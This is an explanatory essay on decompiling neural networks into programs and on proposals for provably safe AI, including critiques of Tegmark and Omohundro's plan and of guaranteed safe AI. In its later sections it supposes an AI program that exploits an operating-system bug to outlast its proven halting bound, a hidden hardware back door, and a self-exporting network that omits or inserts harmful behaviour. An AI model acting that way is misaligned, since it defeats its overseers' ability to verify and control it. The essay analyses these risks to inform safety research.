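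Few people would deploy a network built under these constraints if an ordinary one worked better. In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) start from ordinary small transformers in the style of GPT-2. They first rewrite the network as a program in a version of RASP, the language that Tracr compiles. The rewriting is exact apart from one approximation, which replaces the steps that rescale the network's internal values with linear ones. For a four-layer network that finds the most frequent character in a string, the resulting program has 16,201,616 lines. Huang and colleagues then delete whatever they can without changing the predictions much, and replace learned matrices with standard operations where possible. This leaves three lines, which count the characters and favor the most common one.

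They call a decompilation successful if the program and the network make the same predictions on at least 90 percent of inputs, a much lower bar than MIPS's. By their standard, they decompiled models for 8 of 11 algorithmic tasks and 9 of 17 formal languages (rules for which strings are allowed).

Huang and colleagues trained models on inputs of up to about 50 symbols and tested them on inputs of up to 150. For six tasks and languages, no trained model handled the longer inputs, and they could not decompile any of these models. They argue that such models contain no short program to find, much as Weiss and colleagues suspected of their email network. That is plausible, but models for five other languages did handle the longer inputs and still could not be decompiled, so a failure to extract a program doesn't prove that there isn't one.

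Some of the extracted programs are also only partly code. One model had learned which symbols may come next in a string of brackets nested at most four deep. In its four-line program, the first line measures the share of opening and closing brackets so far, and the second is still a learned function. Huang and colleagues worked out that function's rule from sample inputs and outputs. An opening bracket is allowed if fewer than four are open, a closing bracket is allowed if any are open, and the string may end if none are.

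### Larger networks and language models

AI agents can now do some of this translation themselves. In November 2026 researchers at MIT reported that GPT-6 Astra, a language model from OpenAI, can write the weights of a small neural network without training it. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) had Astra write a network of about 20,000 weights that plays Breakout, a game of bouncing a ball off a paddle to break bricks. They then asked two agents, one running on Astra and one on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, to turn the network into Python. The agents could analyze the weights with code but were told not to run the network. Both finished within about six minutes, and both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested.

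The network is far larger than any that MIPS handled, but it was an easy target because Astra had designed a strategy and then encoded it. The encoding used only about 4 percent of the weights and made many of them large enough to act as on/off switches, whereas a trained network uses nearly all its weights and their values are small. In this respect the result resembles decompiling Tracr's networks.

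Goworek and colleagues also tested Astra on networks they had trained on three new games. It could usually tell where things were on the board but not how the game worked. For a game of Whac-A-Mole, it found all nine holes and named the game in all three runs, but wrongly concluded that the player collects moles by stepping on them. The player actually has to stand still to hit one. The two experiments aren't quite comparable, because Astra had no tools for the trained networks. It might have done better with code to analyze the weights.

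In another test, they asked Astra to write a network that recognizes handwritten digits. Its networks averaged 50 percent accuracy, while a trained network of the same shape gets 97 percent. A programmer can state a simple strategy for Breakout in a few rules, but nobody knows a comparably short set of rules for recognizing a handwritten 9. A trained network that does it may not contain any such rules to extract.

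Of these projects, only *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis* (Hayes, Li and Andreas, 2026) covers language models that people actually use, and it covers only their attention heads. Hayes, Li and Andreas studied models including GPT-2, TinyLlama-1.1B and Llama-3B. They recorded how strongly each head attends from each word to the others, showed a summary to a language model, and asked it for a Python function that predicts the pattern from the text alone. The library of 1,664 programs cost about $150.

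A program's score is the overlap between its attention pattern and the head's real one, calculated by adding up the smaller of the two weights at each position and dividing by the sum of the larger ones. Suppose a head puts 0.8 of its attention on the previous word and 0.2 on the first, and the program puts everything on the previous word. The overlap is 0.8 / 1.2, or 67 percent. The best program for each head scored about 60 to 80 percent on average, depending on the model (the paper gives two different averages for GPT-2 and for TinyLlama).

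Hayes and colleagues then replaced the heads' own patterns with the programs. Replacing a quarter of the heads raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by as little as 16 percent. The increase was small partly because they replaced the best-matched heads first, and many of those do very little. In TinyLlama, deleting up to about a quarter of the heads did no more damage than replacing the same ones. Beyond that point, replacement did less damage than deletion, so the programs do capture some of the heads' behavior. But they describe only where a head attends. The original weights still determine what the head does with the information and everything the rest of the network computes.

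A frontier model is much further away. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a January 2025 review by Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, including Michaud and Tegmark, divides reverse engineering into three steps: split the network into parts, describe what each part does, and test the descriptions. At that time, researchers had no satisfactory way to do even the first step. Single neurons and attention heads are poor units because they often respond to several unrelated things, and the review found that the alternatives lacked solid theoretical foundations. MIPS largely avoids this problem by making the network so small that it hardly needs splitting. Its binary adder has about 30 weights, while Llama-3B, a small language model by current standards, has about 3 billion.

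Scale may not be the only obstacle. Huang and colleagues think it unlikely that a whole language model could be written as a simple program, because its training text is so varied. They think it more plausible that such a model contains small programs for particular tasks, such as continuing a phrase that appeared earlier in the text.

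## Proving the program correct, and the argument for provably safe AI

Michaud and colleagues proved only one program correct, the binary adder, and they did not use MIPS for the proof. *Opening the AI Black Box* describes how they rewrote the program in Dafny, a language whose tools check proofs that code meets its specification, and added annotations by hand until Dafny could verify it. The Dafny version is 113 lines long, compared with 11 lines for the Python version.

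The main line of the specification requires the output to match Dafny's own addition of 10-bit numbers. Many of the annotations concern the loop. To prove something about a loop, Dafny needs an invariant, a statement that is true before the first pass and stays true after every pass. Here the invariant describes the carry from the previous column. There is a carry if at least one of the two input bits was 1, unless exactly one was 1 and the digit written was also 1. (In that case no carry came in, so none goes out.)

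The proof covers all 2²⁰ pairs of 10-bit numbers, about 1.05 million, including any that were not in the training data. The sum also has only ten bits, so 600 + 500 gives 76 (1,100 − 1,024). The proof does not cover longer numbers, because the loop always runs ten times, although *Opening the AI Black Box* says the program correctly adds "any" binary numbers.

The stronger claim is true of the algorithm, and the proof is short. In each column, the two input bits plus the old carry equal the new digit plus twice the new carry. There are only eight cases to check. If we multiply column i by its place value, 2ⁱ, and add up n columns, all the carries cancel except the last:

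first number + second number = output + 2ⁿ × last carry

This holds for any n, so a program that looped over the whole input and wrote out the last carry would add numbers of any length. The Dafny proof is for a different program.

For ten-bit numbers, a proof is unnecessary because a computer can run the program on all 1.05 million pairs in seconds. Testing the network on the same pairs would also settle whether it is correct, which the Dafny proof does not show.

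### Proving the network itself correct

One could also try to prove that the network adds correctly at every input length. The proof would draw a small box around each of the network's four clusters of hidden states. Sixteen checks would show that the update function sends every point in each box into the correct next box, for each pair of input bits. Four more would show that the readout gives the correct digit everywhere in each box, and another four that the first step, which starts from zero, lands in the correct box. If all the checks passed, the hidden state would always be in the correct box, and the network would add correctly for as long as it ran. If a check on the update failed, states from the same cluster might drift apart, as they did in Kolen's network.

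Each check is manageable because a ReLU neuron is either off or linear. The adder's update has four such neurons, so there are at most 16 combinations of on and off, and the update is linear within each one. But every extra neuron can double the number of combinations, so this method soon becomes impractical.

Michaud and colleagues did not attempt a proof of this kind, and the larger proposal behind MIPS avoids it. In *Provably Safe Systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) expected that powerful AI with a safety proof would generally not be a neural network.

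### From one adder to provably safe AI

Tegmark and Omohundro start from the fact that even a superintelligent AI can't prove a false theorem or do something that is provably impossible. Their plan has four steps:

1. People use neural networks to learn a skill, but not to run it afterwards.
2. AI extracts what the network has learned and rewrites it as ordinary code.
3. AI proves that the code meets a specification written by humans.
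4. Powerful hardware runs only code that comes with such a proof.

Learning needs a neural network because gradient descent can improve it a little at a time, but can't guide a search through possible Python programs in the same way. This advantage no longer matters once training is over, and Tegmark and Omohundro argue that ordinary software could then do the same job just as efficiently.

The proof step relies on proofs being much easier to check than to find. The number of candidate proofs grows exponentially with length, but a Python program of about 300 lines can check any proof in the standard foundations of mathematics. People would have to understand the specification and the checker, but not the code or the proof. Breaking a proof into parts makes the search much easier. If there are 2ⁿ candidates of length n, two searches at n = 20 cover about 2 million candidates, while one search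 at n = 40 covers about a trillion.

Tegmark and Omohundro call this the only path to controllable AGI (artificial general intelligence, AI with roughly the full range of human abilities). They appeal to Gödel's completeness theorem, which says that any statement true in all models has a proof. They argue that if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, and a hostile AGI may find it. But the theorem doesn't limit the proof's length. A computer could be safe even though the shortest proof is too long for anyone to find, or it could have a flaw that is just as hard to find. The theorem is a good reason to want a proof, but failing to find one is weak evidence of danger.

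MIPS supports some of these steps much better than others. The adder shows that a program can replace a trained network without losing anything. Automatic extraction worked for only about half of a set of very small tasks. The proof covered one program and took manual work, and MIPS does not address the hardware.

Tegmark was using the adder as an example before the paper came out. *Thoughts on Max Tegmark's AI verification* (Mayer, 2023) describes a TED talk in which Tegmark presented an "AI neuroscientist" that turns a trained network into a program, and then a proof that the extracted program adds correctly. In his December 2023 talk *Provably Safe AI* (Tegmark, 2023), he called the adder a toy example of why the plan is "not actually impossible" and said the proof covered "any numbers whatsoever".

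He added that the plan's feasibility made it easier to defend a law prohibiting AGI that lacks quantitative safety bounds, similar to the rules for selling drugs. Feasibility matters because the law would be a safety standard if developers can produce such bounds, but a ban on AGI if they can't. One adder is very little evidence about whether they can.

### Skills without a specification

Mayer asked how anyone could prove that a program adds correctly without already knowing how to add. The objection is fair for the Dafny proof, because the specification uses Dafny's built-in addition. But Mayer also points out that it is usually easier to state what a correct answer is than how to get one. For instance, a specification for sorting can require that the output be in order and contain the same items as the input, without including a sorting method.

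Nobody can write a formal specification of the correct answer for many of the tasks neural networks are good at. The correct label for a handwritten 9, for example, is whatever people would call it. One could prove that a digit-reading program never crashes and always returns a single digit, but not that it returns the right one. The lack of a specification is a bigger obstacle than the size of the program, because Tegmark and Omohundro's plan doesn't require anyone to read the program.

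A network's size still affects how hard it is to extract a program from it. There may be no compact program for language, and Mayer objected that interpretability lags far behind what models can do. Tegmark predicted that the vast majority of the trillion or so parameters in a large language model would turn out to store facts. As evidence, he mentioned that his group had found a map of the world inside Meta's language model Llama 2. Researchers could move such facts into a database and prove things about the small part of the model that contains the algorithms.

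Finding facts in a network is much easier than removing them and leaving a working algorithm behind. Even separating the facts from the algorithm cleanly would not guarantee safety. A program that looks up drug doses could provably return the dose stored in its database and still recommend a fatal one because the entry is wrong.

Tegmark and Omohundro answer worries about specifications by proposing to start with the easy ones, and their main example is computer security. They say it is quite easy to specify that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials, and a proof of that would be valuable whether or not AGI ever arrives. It would also make powerful AI systems harder to steal. This is the most convincing part of their case, but securing a computer is a much narrower problem than controlling a superintelligence.

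### Harm in the physical world

The 2023 proposal goes well beyond computer security. In one scenario, terrorists use AGI to design a virus, have a laboratory make it, and then spread it with drones. Tegmark and Omohundro want proofs to block the attack at every stage. The design software would not produce a dangerous virus, and neither the DNA synthesis machines nor the drones would run without a proof of safety.

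Mayer objects that nobody knows how to refer to a human being in a formal specification, let alone say that the program must not kill one. Biology is no easier, and Zac Hatfield-Dodds said in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that one such proposal would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

Tegmark and Omohundro joined fifteen other researchers, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, in writing *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024), which presents a more careful version of the idea. The paper divides the problem into three parts. A world model predicts how the AI's outputs would affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier checks that the AI meets the specification, assuming that the world model is right.

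The guarantee can be a probability. In the simplest example, the world model has a probability of at most ε of being wrong at each step. A policy that is provably safe in the model for n steps is then safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε = 0.001, this lower bound is 99 percent for ten steps but 37 percent for a thousand. A system that runs for a long time would need an extremely accurate model or frequent new proofs.

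Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that specifications are hard to write. Suppose a chatbot must never give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful depends on many facts about the world, so a formal definition would need a very detailed world model. One could instead forbid advice that the AI believes is harmful, but checking that would require reliably reading the network's beliefs, which is the interpretability problem the proof was supposed to avoid.

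The world model is the other weak point. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a later defense of the approach, quotes a critic's example of the Perseverance Mars lander, whose engineers had a guarantee that its software would run as designed but no proof that it would land safely. The paper replies that a model can be reliable without being exact. For example, a model can correctly predict that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees without predicting the actual temperature. Engineers call such a model a sound overapproximation, meaning that it allows for everything that could really happen, and perhaps more.

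It is hard to allow for every possibility and still prove something useful. A DNA synthesis machine that assumed any unfamiliar sequence might be dangerous would refuse almost every new sequence, which is safe but useless for research. A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* called the hope for useful overapproximations "risible", and added that monitoring a system while it runs would be pointless if there really were a guarantee. The point about monitoring is wrong, because the guarantee depends on the world model and a monitor can detect when that model fails. But in biology, it is up to defenders of guaranteed safe AI to produce a model that rules anything out.

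Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI able to carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity would show that accurate world models are possible. That doesn't quite follow, because the AI would need only one plan that works, while a proof has to cover every plan it might try. The AI's world model could also be inside a neural network that nobody can read.

Agustin Martinez Suñe replied to critics that guaranteed safe AI does not depend on a failure rate of zero. This is a fair defense of the 2024 paper, but not of Tegmark's description of the plan in December 2023, when he promised that harm would be impossible "according to the laws of physics".

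### Hardware that refuses unproven code

A correct proof about a program may also fail to guarantee how the program behaves on a real computer. Mayer imagines a program with a proof that it will always halt within a day. The proof contains no mistake, but it leaves out the operating system. The program exploits a bug in Linux, rewrites itself and keeps running.

Tegmark and Omohundro's plan includes the operating system, which would need its own proof, and the hardware. They want graphics processors that won't run unproven code, and perhaps processors that stop unless they receive a steady supply of digital tokens, so that a regulator could shut them down. But they list much of this as future work, including working out how far a real chip can depart from its mathematical description and proving that sensors detect every physically possible kind of tampering. A proof about the software would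 not reveal one attack they mention, in which a hidden capacitor gains a little charge each time the chip executes a rare instruction and eventually opens a back door.

Hatfield-Dodds welcomes verified software but doesn't think it can compete with generally capable AI. Tegmark and Omohundro expect verification to cause no loss of performance. The addition example supports this, but nobody has tested it on anything close to a language model. If verified systems were slower or less capable, the hardware rule would have to apply everywhere, because customers would be eager to buy unrestricted chips from any company that sold them.

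Tegmark and Omohundro also suggest that an inscrutable AI could be required to prove that each action it recommends is safe. This would avoid the need to replace the network with an extracted program, but the specification would be just as hard to write.

### Letting the AI write the code and the proof

Tegmark and Omohundro considered two ways to get code out of a network. Another AI could study its weights, as MIPS does on a small scale, or the network could write out its learned knowledge itself, as a physicist writes down the law of gravity. In 2023 they worried that only an AGI might be able to write out all its knowledge this way, and they noted that some researchers think it would be too late by then.

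By November 2025, Tegmark was relying on networks being able to export what they know as code. In *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2025) conjectured that more intelligent networks can export a larger share of their knowledge this way. As examples, he said that cats can't code and that people can turn a modest fraction of what they know into programs.

Cats and people are weak evidence for a trend. People can write programs that calculate orbits, but they can't write down how they recognize a face, and greater intelligence doesn't obviously help with that. The conjecture also doesn't remove the worry about timing, because the network has to exist and run before it can export anything. Tegmark proposes using the most powerful networks for this work and not deploying them, but until the work is done, safety depends on keeping the network contained.

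The evidence that AI can write verified code is much stronger. Tegmark's word for this is vericoding: a person writes the specification, and an AI writes both the program and the proof. Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A Benchmark for Vericoding*, tested off-the-shelf language models on 12,504 specifications in three languages:

| Language | Specifications | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
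| Dafny | 3,029 | 82% |
| Rust, with the Verus verifier | 2,334 | 44% |
| Lean | 7,141 | 27% |

Existing benchmarks set different tasks in each language, so the table doesn't show that Dafny is the easiest. Zhao, Yang and colleagues designed a fairer comparison, *AlgoVeri*, which uses the same 77 classical algorithms in all three. According to Tegmark, success at the easier task of proving existing Dafny code correct rose from 68 to 96 percent in a year. Michaud and colleagues did a similar task by hand for the adder. These scores are from 2025, and current models would probably do better.

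A high score means the code meets its specification, which may not be what the user wanted. If a specification for sorting requires only that the output be in order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. Tegmark's group is now working with the Beneficial AI Foundation to verify Signal, the encrypted messaging app. Signal is a sensible choice because security properties are among the easier ones to specify.

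Vericoding also removes much of the need for MIPS. If an AI can write a verified adder from a specification, there is no need to train an RNN and extract the adder from it. Extraction is still valuable when a network has discovered a method that nobody knows how to program and people can specify what counts as a correct result. MIPS has not yet produced an example of such a method.

Tegmark's *Neural network interpretability* (September 2026) describes the "ultimate interpretability challenge" as getting AI systems to "self-export" their algorithms and knowledge into formally verified code. The network would write this code itself, whereas MIPS reads the weights and doesn't need the network's cooperation. A network that writes its own replacement could leave things out or add something harmful, and the proof would catch this only if the change violated the specification.
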